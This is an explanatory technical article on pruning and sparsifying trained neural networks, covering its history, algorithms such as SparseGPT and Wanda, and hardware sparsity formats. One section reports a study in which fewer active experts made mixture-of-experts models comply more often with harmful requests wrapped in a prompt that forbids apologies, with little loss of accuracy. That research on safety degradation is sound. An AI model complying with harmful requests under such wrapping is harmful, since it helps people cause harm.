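# Converting trained neural networks to sparse form, and whether their behaviour and goals survive

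## Dense networks, sparse networks and four senses of "preserved"

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training sets their values. A dense network uses every weight on every input. In a sparse network, many weights are zero, or only part of the network runs on a given input. Sparse networks can need less memory and less arithmetic, which matters because the largest publicly known language models have around a trillion weights or more, according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025).

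Some sparse networks are sparse from the start of training. Others are produced by conversion, which is any procedure that starts from trained dense weights and ends with a sparse network. A conversion can preserve the original network in one sense but not in another.

### One layer, worked by hand

The basic operation is a matrix multiplication. Here is a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

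$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.2 & -1\\ 0.1 & 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6.2\\1.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix holds the weights, one row per neuron. The top neuron computes 2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 6.2. Real layers often add a constant, called the bias, to each output, so the general form is $y = Wx + b$. An activation function is then applied to the result. The simplest one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

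A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are Transformers, stacks of blocks that each contain two kinds of layer. The feed-forward layer treats each token separately: a matrix multiplication, an activation function, another matrix multiplication. The attention layer lets tokens exchange information. From each token it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, using three weight matrices. It compares queries with keys to get a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into shares that add up to one (the softmax function), and uses the shares to average the values:

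$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In a model that writes text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### Where sparsity can enter

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, or deletes whole neurons, experts or layers. If we prune the two smallest weights in the example, 0.2 and 0.1, the output changes from (6.2, 1.3) to (6, 1). Removing the smaller weight causes the larger change, because that weight multiplies a larger input. The effect of pruning also depends on the input. For the input (0, 1, 3), the original layer gives (−2.8, 10) before ReLU and the pruned layer gives (−3, 10), so both give (0, 10) after ReLU.

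Zero activations also save work. The third input in the example is zero, so the third column of the matrix contributes nothing, and the computer doesn't need to fetch it from memory. *ActTail* (2026) describes methods that skip the weights belonging to zero activations. ReLU produces these zeros by itself, but GELU and Swish, the smoother functions common in language models, mostly shrink small values without reaching zero, so a conversion has to create the zeros.

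Sparsity can also take the form of a choice between subnetworks. A mixture of experts replaces one feed-forward layer with several smaller ones, the experts, and adds a small network, the router, that scores them for each token. Only the $k$ highest-scoring experts run. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, write the output, leaving aside any experts that process every token, as

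$$y(x)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_k(x)} w_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{T}_k(x)$ is the set of selected experts, $f_i$ is an expert and $w_i$ its weight in the sum. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts per layer and runs eight, so that each token uses 3.4 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters (weights and biases together).

Attention can be made sparse without removing any weights. Each token attends to only a selected subset of earlier tokens, which reduces the number of token pairs. With dense attention, a text of 1,000 tokens yields about half a million pairs, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that number.

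Pruning removes weights for every input, whereas the other forms of sparsity usually depend on the input. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, calls the fixed kind model sparsity and the changing kind ephemeral sparsity. Different forms of sparsity can be combined in one network. For example, each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is itself a feed-forward layer, and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found comparable levels of activation sparsity inside experts and in dense models.

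### What training puts into the weights

A language model gets its weights in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge and fluency this way. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, they compare alternative answers and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely.

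Refusal of harmful requests and similar tendencies come mostly from these later stages, though *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that Qwen models refuse some requests after pre-training alone. A conversion works on the finished weights, which carry no labels showing whether they serve grammar or refusal. A method that ranks weights by their effect on ordinary text may therefore remove either.

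### Average performance

Most papers on conversion measure scores on standard tests. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, divide the converted network's score on a test by the original's score on the same test and call the ratio retention:

$$r_c(M)=\frac{\text{score}_c(M)}{\text{score}_c(M_0)}$$

Deleting two of the sixteen blocks of Llama-3.2-1B, a small instruction-tuned model, damaged some abilities so much more than others that an average would not describe any of them. Before any further training, retention was 0.76 for knowledge questions, 0.43 for following instructions, 0.06 for producing valid structured output and 0.00 for calling software functions.

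Even the retention figure of 0.76 overstates how much knowledge survived. The knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing earns 0.25, and the original model scored only 0.32. When Dhoka and colleagues subtract the guessing level from both scores, retention falls to −0.05, so no measurable knowledge was left.

Multiple choice can also mislead. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that can still pick a correct answer from a list but can no longer produce it unaided. In a heavily pruned Qwen model, performance in English barely dropped, while open-ended answers in languages such as Swahili got much worse.

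### Agreement on individual outputs

Suppose the original network answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the converted one gets 50 of those wrong but 50 others right. Retention is exactly 1, yet 100 answers have flipped. A flip is a test item on which the two networks give answers of different kinds, such as right and wrong, or refusal and compliance. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that Dutta and colleagues found flips between right and wrong on 5 to 13.6% of answers in compressed models whose accuracy had fallen by less than 2%. Those models were quantized, which is a different kind of compression discussed below.

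If a converted network gave the same output as the original on every possible input, it would be preserved in every other sense too, but a test can cover only a tiny fraction of those inputs. Even an unmodified network can give different outputs for the same input, because the arithmetic of graphics processors is not exactly reproducible when they handle many requests together. To measure this effect, Potraghloo and colleagues reran their unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, and the share of harmful responses changed by up to 2.75 percentage points. Smaller differences between an original network and its converted version may therefore come from the hardware rather than the conversion.

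### Dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency that training instilled, such as refusing harmful requests. A converted network may keep this disposition even if it words every refusal differently. It may also lose the disposition while matching the original on 99% of answers, if the other 1% are its answers to harmful requests.

Potraghloo and colleagues give a clear example of a model's disposition changing while its performance stays almost the same, although they made mixture-of-experts models sparser rather than converting dense ones. They cut the number of experts per token by at most about a third and sent the models 472 harmful requests, wrapped in a prompt that forbids apologies and disclaimers. When Qwen1.5-MoE went from four selected experts per token to three, the share of requests that drew a harmful response rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, according to an automated judge. The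 rise was smaller by human labels, at 13.6 points compared with the judge's 18.4. The rise was 9.5 points on OLMoE and 6.6 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These three models lost at most 1.8 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have noticed almost nothing.

Six of the nine models showed no significant rise under this prompt, and two of those six, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer.

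### The learned objective

A network's learned objective is what its choices tend to bring about across situations, including ones unlike its training, and it may differ from what the trainers intended. Either the objective or performance can change without the other. A pruned chess program might lose far more games while its moves still tended towards winning. A network might also keep every test score but steer towards a different outcome in a situation that no test covers. None of the studies above measures the learned objective. Evidence about learned objectives after conversion is scarce and mostly indirect, and a good score in any of the other senses is weak grounds for assuming that the objective was preserved.

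### Pruning from 1990 to the lottery ticket hypothesis

Around 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, asked which weights a trained network could best do without. They defined the saliency of a weight as the change in training error that its deletion causes. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring again would have taken far too long, so they approximated the change in the error $E$ when the weights $u_i$ shift by small amounts $\delta u_i$:

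$$\delta E=\sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i+\tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j}h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j+\dots$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to a weight and the $h$ terms are second derivatives, which describe its curvature. At the end of training the error sits at a minimum, so the slopes are zero and the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the cross terms and everything of higher order. Deleting weight $k$ means $\delta u_k=-u_k$, which leaves

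$$s_k=\tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2$$

A weight's importance therefore depends on how steeply the error changes with it, as well as on its size. Their method was to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete the weights with the lowest saliencies, and train again.

They tested it on a network for reading handwritten digits with 2,578 free parameters. Deleting parameters by saliency did clearly less harm than deleting them by size. After retraining, performance stayed almost the same with up to 60% of the parameters deleted. The approximation held until about 30% were deleted, after which the neglected terms began to matter. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included the cross terms and reported that both deletion by size and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights.

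The 1990 paper also contains an early case in which two measures of performance moved in opposite directions. Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from an older digit network. Its squared error grew tenfold on the training set and by half on new data, yet it misclassified fewer test digits than before.

Even for 2,578 parameters, the full table of second derivatives has about 6.5 million entries. As networks grew, a cruder rule, deleting the smallest weights, became more common in the 2010s. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, and retrained the rest, in several rounds where necessary. This reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with its error rate unchanged at 42.8%. Retraining let them remove about eight-ninths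 of the connections before accuracy fell, compared with about half without it, but it took 173 hours, against 75 for the original training. They advised keeping the trained values of the surviving weights, because layers that restarted from random values did not recover a good solution.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network from random starting weights $\theta_0$, pruned the smallest weights, and recorded the positions of the remaining weights in a mask $m$ of ones and zeros. They then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained this smaller network, $m\odot\theta_0$, by itself. Their hypothesis is that a dense network with random weights contains a subnetwork that, when trained by itself, can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They called such subnetworks winning tickets and found ones that were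 10 to 20% of the original size or less. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate when they started from new random values.

The experiment shows that certain connections, with certain starting values, are enough to learn a task again. It cannot show that a small core of a trained network holds everything the network has learned, because it keeps only the mask from training. Frankle and Carbin measured accuracy and speed of learning on small image tasks, and did not test whether the retrained subnetwork otherwise behaves like the original.

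The result also did not hold at larger scale without a change to the method. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested it on ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. Subnetworks retrained from their initial weights reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above randomly chosen subnetworks at 73.1%. They matched the full network only when retrained from weights saved early in training. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), later work used the same method to find winning tickets in Transformers.

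In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared networks' individual predictions. Winning tickets for ResNet-50 disagreed on 9.4% of images with the pruned network that had supplied their mask. Networks with the same mask but random starting weights disagreed with that pruned network on 20.3%. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution. Networks pruned from other random starts had practically the same accuracy as the first pruned network, about 75.6%, but disagreed with it on 16% of images, so accuracy reveals little about whether networks make the same predictions.

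### Quantization and distillation

Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. If we round the small matrix above to the nearest quarter, 0.2 becomes 0.25 and 0.1 becomes 0. Rounding can therefore create some zeros by accident, and Tasou and colleagues count quantization as sparsification in a wider sense. But quantization is meant to make weights less precise, not to remove them, and it can damage a model differently. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a pruning method, Wanda, with a four-bit format, NF4, on harmful requests. With half of its weights pruned, the model complied less often, but largely because more of its output was incoherent. The four-bit model still genuinely refused 33.9% of requests and produced incoherent output for only 1.9%. Findings about quantized models, such as the flips that Dutta and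 colleagues counted, therefore give only a hint of how pruned models behave.

Distillation trains a new network, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the old. The new network receives none of the old one's weights, so it can learn only what shows in those outputs. In practice, people combine distillation with conversion. After deleting blocks from a model, Dhoka and colleagues had the unpruned version write answers to several thousand prompts and trained the pruned version on them. The training data came from the original model, as in distillation, but this is still recovery training after a conversion because it started from the weights that survived the pruning.

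## Which kinds of sparsity make hardware faster

Setting a weight to zero doesn't save time by itself, because a graphics processor (GPU) multiplies matrices in full rectangular blocks, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. To skip the zeros, the GPU needs a record of where the nonzero weights are.

Recording which weights are zero takes little memory. If half of a matrix's 16-bit weights are zero, in scattered places, you can store only the nonzero weights plus one bit per position to mark where they are, which reduces the average from 16 bits per position to 9. Saving time is harder. One row may keep 40 weights out of a stretch of 64 and the next row only 25, so the blocks no longer line up, and the inputs that the remaining weights need are scattered in memory. GPUs are fast because thousands of arithmetic units do the same thing to neighbouring data.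 Scattered zeros break that regularity, which can add more time than skipping the multiplications saves.

Deleting whole neurons or layers leaves smaller dense matrices, which run faster on any chip. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) reports that such coarse deletion loses more accuracy than removing scattered weights, unless further training follows. A mixture of experts also skips whole matrices, although the requests in a large batch may together need nearly all the experts. As a compromise, chip makers have put most of their effort into small fixed patterns of zeros that the hardware can rely on.

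### Memory-limited and arithmetic-limited work

How much time sparsity saves depends on whether memory speed or arithmetic speed limits the GPU. A language model can process the tokens of a prompt together, but it generates its answer one token at a time. For a single user, the GPU fetches nearly every weight from memory for each token it generates. Fetching a weight takes longer than multiplying by it, so memory speed is the limit. With a long prompt or a large batch of requests, the GPU uses each fetched weight for many tokens, so arithmetic speed matters more.

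Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, measured both cases for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The model's 16-bit weights take up 15 GiB of memory. With a single request, it generated 136 tokens per second, which requires fetching roughly 2,000 GiB of weights per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, it generated a total of 6,424 tokens per second, because each fetch served 64 tokens. It processed prompts at 41,400 tokens per second.

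Smaller storage speeds up memory-limited work, and fewer multiplications speed up arithmetic-limited work. A sparse format may greatly reduce storage but barely reduce multiplications, or the reverse.

### The 2:4 format

In 2:4 sparsity, at most two of every four consecutive weights in a row are nonzero. NVIDIA has supported this pattern in every GPU generation since Ampere. For example, the GPU stores the group (0.9, 0, 0, −0.4) as the values 0.9 and −0.4, each with a two-bit index giving its position (0 and 3). It uses the indices to select the first and fourth inputs and multiplies only those. Every group stores the same number of values, so the data layout stays regular. One instruction covers twice as many weights as its dense counterpart, which limits the speedup to a factor of two.

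Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse. Weights are the better choice because a developer can prune and compress them once, in advance. The GPU would have to prune and compress activations again for every input, which would reduce the speedup.

The indices also take up space. Four 16-bit weights occupy 64 bits in dense form. In 2:4 form the two values take 32 bits and the indices 4, which makes 36 bits, or 56%. Four 4-bit weights occupy 16 bits in dense form and 8 + 4 = 12 bits in 2:4 form, or 75%. For weights of $b$ bits, the ratio is

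$$\frac{2b+4}{4b}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{b}$$

Quantization shrinks the values but not the indices, so sparsity saves less memory on an already quantized network. At two bits per weight, 2:4 sparsity would save nothing. A 2:4 matrix with 4-bit values takes three bits per original weight, so a developer could instead keep all the weights in the same memory by rounding them to three bits.

The speed gain also depends on the workload. Lee and colleagues timed the matrix multiplications of Qwen3-32B on a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU. 2:4 sparsity nearly doubled the speed when the GPU processed many tokens at once, but it gained little with few tokens and was sometimes slower than dense multiplication.

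### Sparsity against quantization

In theory, 2:4 sparsity and halving the number of bits each double the speed of arithmetic. In October 2026 Qin compared them on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with timings on three GPUs (the L40S, the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000). Whenever the GPU supported a lower precision, quantizing to it was faster and more accurate than using 2:4 sparsity.

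The reason lies in the kind of error each makes. With quantization, each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error. Sparsity deletes two weights in four, and no amount of precision in the other two brings them back. Qin measures this loss as the share of the matrix's squared weights that disappears:

$$e_{2:4}=\frac{\sum_g\left(a_{g1}^2+a_{g2}^2\right)}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

Here $a_{g1}$ and $a_{g2}$ are the two smallest weights in group $g$, and the sum in the denominator is over all the weights. The group (2, 0.2, −1, 0.1) loses 0.05 of 5.05, or 1%. The group (1, 0.9, −1.1, 0.8) loses 1.45 of 3.66, or 40%, because its members are nearly equal in size. Weights drawn from a normal distribution lose 13.2% on average, a relative error of about 36%. A dense format that takes no more storage has an error of 0.6% at eight bits, 5.5% at five, 11.7% at four and 27.4% at three, so quantization has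 a lower error at every precision that the GPUs can multiply in.

Real layers behaved much the same way. With 16-bit values, layers pruned to 2:4 had about seven times the output error of dense 8-bit arithmetic and ran at 74 to 89% of its speed, depending on the GPU. On the RTX PRO 6000, which can multiply 4-bit numbers, 2:4 with 8-bit values had about twice the error and two-thirds the speed of NVIDIA's dense 4-bit format.

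Errors in single layers did not always predict how well the whole model would perform. Qin therefore took the fifteen comparisons in which the two methods came closest and ran the full models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The sparse version was significantly worse in seven of these comparisons and significantly better in none. It did better on some other measures, mostly when Qin pruned attention scores instead of weights.

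The choice changes when a network already runs at the lowest precision its GPU supports in practice, which is eight bits on the L40S and H100. On those GPUs, 2:4 sparsity made 8-bit multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. The table gives Qin's results for complete models running on one H100 in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models.

| Format | Weights in memory | Prompt tokens per second | Written tokens per second, 1 request | Written tokens per second, 64 requests | GSM8K |
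|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 15.0 GiB | 41,400 | 136 | 6,424 | 59.6% |
| 2:4, 16-bit | 9.3 GiB | 40,700 | 115 | 6,477 | 62.4% |
| Dense, 8-bit | 8.5 GiB | 58,900 | 198 | 8,556 | 56.8% |
| 2:4, 8-bit | 6.1 GiB | 74,600 | 234 | 9,914 | 61.2% |

At 16 bits, sparsity cut memory use by more than a third but did not make the model faster. At 8 bits, it sped up prompt processing by 27% and text generation by 16 to 18%. This speedup came from the sparse arithmetic, since it vanished when Qin served the same pruned weights as dense weights. The differences in GSM8K scores are too small to be statistically significant on the 250 problems used.

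The sparse model in the table, Sparse-Llama, reached those scores only after its developers pruned it and then trained it on 13 billion tokens. When Qin pruned the 8-bit model without further training, its GSM8K score fell from 55% to 3%. Qin also trained a pruned model on one billion tokens. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 8.25, close to Sparse-Llama's 8.19, but it solved only half as many of the mathematics problems. The comparison shows that a pruned model can recover its fluency long before its ability to solve problems. It doesn't show whether the amount or the kind of training data restored Sparse-Llama's reasoning, because the two models' data differed in both.

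NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs require a different pattern at four bits, their lowest precision. The pattern divides every eight weights into four adjacent pairs and keeps two of the pairs. Each pair needs only one index, so eight 4-bit weights shrink from 32 bits to 20, or 63% of their original size, not counting the scale factors that such formats also store. But choosing whole pairs discards about 1.5 times as much as choosing single weights. The format ran 1.4 times as fast as dense 4-bit arithmetic. After a billion tokens of training, Qin's model in this format solved 13% of the GSM8K problems, against 46% for the dense 4-bit model.

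### Milder patterns on the same hardware

Since deleting half the weights does so much damage, several groups have looked for ways to delete fewer and still use the 2:4 circuits. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from patterns such as 6:8, in which up to six of every eight weights are nonzero. Serving programs normally treat such a matrix as dense, so its zeros bring no benefit.

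SlideSparse rewrites each group of eight as three overlapping windows of four, covering positions 0–3, 2–5 and 4–7. Each window takes at most two of the nonzero weights and leaves any others to the next. If the group is $(a,b,c,d,e,f,0,0)$, the windows become

$$(a,b,0,0)\quad(c,d,0,0)\quad(e,f,0,0)$$

Each of the three windows fits the 2:4 format. The GPU copies the inputs to match, so the second window, for example, multiplies inputs 2 to 5. The three results add up to exactly the original sum. The windows hold twelve positions instead of the original eight, but the sparse circuits process twelve in the time that dense circuits need for six. The best possible speedup is therefore 8/6, or about 1.33.

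Shao and colleagues reached that limit with Qwen2.5-7B on an A100 GPU, using 8-bit arithmetic and long inputs. On an RTX 4090, a consumer card, prompt processing was 1.18 to 1.19 times as fast. Text generation sped up less, and Lee and colleagues found it was at most 1.04 times as fast on a B200 with 8-bit floating-point numbers. This is partly because the sparse format saves little memory. Three 2:4 groups of 8-bit weights take 60 bits, while the eight dense weights they replace take 64, so work limited by memory speeds up only slightly.

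The milder 6:8 pattern preserved far more accuracy than 2:4. On a set of reasoning tests, the dense Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.0%, the 6:8 version 51.6% and the 2:4 version 15.3%. The 1.33-fold speedup, however, comes from a different model. The paper also gives two accounts of how the sparse versions were made. One passage describes fine-tuning under identical settings, and another describes pruning finished models by weight size alone.

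SpenseGPT, a method from Lee and colleagues, combines the two formats. It leaves part of each feed-forward matrix dense and prunes the rest to 2:4, so the GPU can run its standard dense and sparse routines one after the other without copying inputs. With half of each matrix left dense, Qwen3-32B averaged 70.8% on four tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, against 71.7% for the original. With the feed-forward layers entirely in 2:4 form, the average was 60.3% under one pruning method and 19.0% under another, so the choice of which weights to remove matters as much as the pattern. None of these versions was trained further after pruning. SpenseGPT made text generation up to 1.2 times as fast on a B200 GPU handling 32 requests at once.

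### Support in software and in other chips

Software support for 2:4 has shrunk while hardware support has grown. In December 2024, Red Hat (2024) announced 2:4 routines for vLLM that combined sparsity with 8-bit numbers. The developers removed the routines in March 2026, and the release notes for version 0.19.0 list the removal. *LLM Compressor*, vLLM's companion tool for preparing models for serving, also dropped the format, "due to lack of hardware support and usage". Qin attributes both removals to low use and had to run the serving tests on an older release of vLLM. Getting the speedups in the table now requires an old version or a custom extension such as SlideSparse.

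Lack of hardware support is an odd reason, given how many chips now offer the feature. Lee and colleagues list NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs and Meta's MTIA accelerators as supporting 2:4. Amazon's Trainium3 accepts a wider range of patterns, of which Tom's Hardware names seven, from 1:2, which keeps half of the weights, to 4:16, which keeps a quarter. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists a peak of 2,517 trillion operations per second for sparse 16-bit arithmetic, against 671 for dense. But the chip has the same peak with dense 8-bit numbers, so its users must choose between removing weights and rounding them, as in Qin's study.

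NVIDIA says its next GPU generation, Rubin, extends sparsity beyond pruned weights, with hardware that compresses attention scores into 2:4 form as the model runs. On the GPUs that Qin tested, pruning and compressing those scores made 16-bit attention arithmetic run at about half the speed of the dense version, so doing this work in hardware could remove an obstacle. Tom's Hardware notes that Rubin's advertised peak of 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for inference also depends on sparsity.

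## Removing individual weights from a trained network

A sparsity pattern such as 2:4 determines how many weights to delete, but not which ones. Han and colleagues deleted the smallest weights and then retrained the network for longer than its original training had taken. Few people have enough compute to do that with a language model of many billions of weights. One-shot pruning skips retraining and uses a small sample of text to choose which weights to delete, finishing within hours. Other methods retrain the sparse network, but on far less text than the original training used.

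### The layer-wise objective

Testing the whole model after every possible deletion would take far too long, so one-shot methods usually prune one layer at a time. They run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the network and record the inputs that reach each layer. They then look for a sparse version of the layer that turns those inputs into nearly the same outputs. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, write the problem as

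$$\min_{M,\widehat W}\ \lVert WX-(M\odot\widehat W)X\rVert_2^2$$

$W$ holds the layer's trained weights, and $X$ has one column of inputs for each calibration token. $M$ is a mask of ones and zeros with the required number or pattern of zeros, and $\widehat W$ holds new values for the weights that are kept. The expression is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's outputs.

The objective contains no correct answers or test scores. It rests on the assumption that if every layer still gives about the same outputs, the network as a whole will too. It also covers only the inputs in $X$, so it does not limit how the layer's response to other text may change.

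Finding the best mask and the best weights together is NP-hard, so an exact solution is unrealistic for a large layer. The hard part is choosing the mask, because once it is fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the best weights.

### The second-order rule

Each output of a layer depends on its own row of weights, so we can treat one row $w$ at a time. If we change the row by $\delta$, the squared error in its output is $\delta^T XX^T\delta$. This equals $\tfrac12\delta^T H\delta$, where $H=2XX^T$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error.

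Deleting weight $q$ means that $\delta_q=-w_q$. The other entries of $\delta$ are free, and we want the values that make the error smallest. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the minimum satisfies

$$H\delta+\lambda e_q=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=-\lambda H^{-1}e_q$$

where $e_q$ has a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. Entry $q$ of this vector is $-\lambda[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. It must equal $-w_q$, which gives $\lambda=w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. Putting that back gives the correction to the row and the cost of the deletion:

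$$\delta=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad \text{cost}_q=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

This is the rule behind Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork published in 1992. They applied it to the training error of a whole network, which a quadratic formula only approximates. The layer-wise error is quadratic, so here the rule is exact for each single deletion. Frantar and Alistarh define $H$ without the factor of 2, which removes the ½ from the formula for the increase in error.

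If the inputs are uncorrelated, $H$ has entries only on its diagonal, and the cost becomes $\tfrac12 h_{qq}w_q^2$, the saliency that Le Cun and colleagues used. Correlated inputs make the correction valuable. Take two weights, both equal to 1, with

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the first weight and leaving the second alone increases the error by 0.5. The rule also raises the second weight to 1.8, and the error then increases by only 0.18. The two inputs tend to rise and fall together, so a larger second weight can replace most of what the first contributed.

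### SparseGPT

Applying the rule exactly is too slow for a large model. Each row loses different weights, so each row needs its own inverse matrix, and the total work grows with the fourth power of the layer's width.

SparseGPT avoids this by going through the columns of the weight matrix in a fixed order, from left to right. When it deletes a weight, it corrects only the weights further right in the same row. All the rows can then share one sequence of inverse matrices, each computed from the previous one in a single elimination step, so the amount of computation now grows with the cube of the width. The correction is weaker, however, because fewer weights are available to compensate for each error.

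SparseGPT chooses the mask for 128 columns at a time as it prunes, so later choices take earlier corrections into account. It compares how much error deleting each weight would add. For 2:4 sparsity, it uses blocks of four columns and deletes the two weights in each row of the block whose deletion would add the least error.

Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in about four hours on one A100 GPU. AdaPrune, an earlier method, took about as long to prune a model with 1.3 billion.

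SparseGPT's left-to-right order can matter a great deal. SpenseGPT+, a version of SpenseGPT, scores the neurons in each feed-forward layer and leaves the most important ones dense. It moves these neurons to the end of the matrix before running SparseGPT, which can then adjust their weights to compensate for errors from pruning the rest. Lee and colleagues reached their 70.8% average for Qwen3-32B this way. The average was 28.5% when they left the same neurons in their original places and 29.6% when they moved them to the front. They attribute the difference to the lost room for correcting errors. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same model still averaged 60.3% when ordinary SparseGPT pruned every feed-forward weight group to 2:4.

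### Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a much cheaper method, Wanda. It gives each weight the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

The second factor is the norm of input $j$, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all calibration tokens. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row and leaves the others unchanged.

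Wanda's score follows from the second-order rule. If we ignore correlations by keeping only the diagonal of $XX^T$, the error from deleting a weight becomes $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$, which is the square of this score. Sun and colleagues therefore describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage, applied to each neuron's output instead of the training error. Wanda needs no inverse matrices, and computing its scores for LLaMA-65B took 5.6 seconds, compared with 1,353 for SparseGPT.

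Here is a row of four weights, of which we want to keep two:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Input norm | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Wanda score | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Magnitude pruning keeps the first and third weights, while Wanda keeps the second and fourth. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error is the sum of the squared scores of the deleted weights, which is 1.0² + 0.6² = 1.36 for magnitude pruning and 0.09² + 0.5² ≈ 0.26 for Wanda.

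Correlations between inputs can reverse the result. Suppose the fourth input is always 0.4 times the second, which is consistent with their norms. Their contributions then have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so deleting both weights gives an error of only (1.0 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and magnitude pruning has a lower error than Wanda here. Correcting the remaining weights does better than either. We can delete the first and fourth weights and change the second from −0.2 to −0.08, which exactly compensates for deleting the fourth. The remaining error is 0.008, all from deleting the first.

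Input norms matter so much because they vary widely in large language models. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Dettmers and colleagues that in models above roughly six billion parameters, a few features are about 100 times larger than the typical one. Pruning by magnitude can delete small weights applied to these features. Sun and colleagues found that removing 10% of Pythia-12B's weights by magnitude raised its perplexity from 8.6 to 128, while removing half of them with Wanda raised it only to 11.3. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) explains that pruning by magnitude becomes Wanda if you first rescale the inputs to equal norms and the weights to match.

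Deleting the same share of weights from every row also helped. With LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, this change alone improved Wanda's perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26 and magnitude pruning's from 17.3 to 13.4. But it made image classifiers slightly worse, and *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* reports that it slightly hurts results when the method also updates the remaining weights.

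### How much one-shot pruning preserves

The table gives perplexities that Sun and colleagues measured on Wikipedia text, without any training after pruning. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In the 4:8 pattern, four of every eight consecutive weights remain.

| Pattern | LLaMA-7B, magnitude | LLaMA-7B, SparseGPT | LLaMA-7B, Wanda | LLaMA-2-70B, SparseGPT | LLaMA-2-70B, Wanda |
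|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 50%, any positions | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| 4:8 | 16.84 | 8.61 | 8.57 | 4.59 | 4.47 |
| 2:4 | 42.13 | 11.00 | 11.53 | 5.40 | 5.16 |
| 60%, any positions | about 600 | 10.51 | 10.66 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 80%, any positions | about 100,000 | about 200 | about 5,000 | 25.86 | about 100 |

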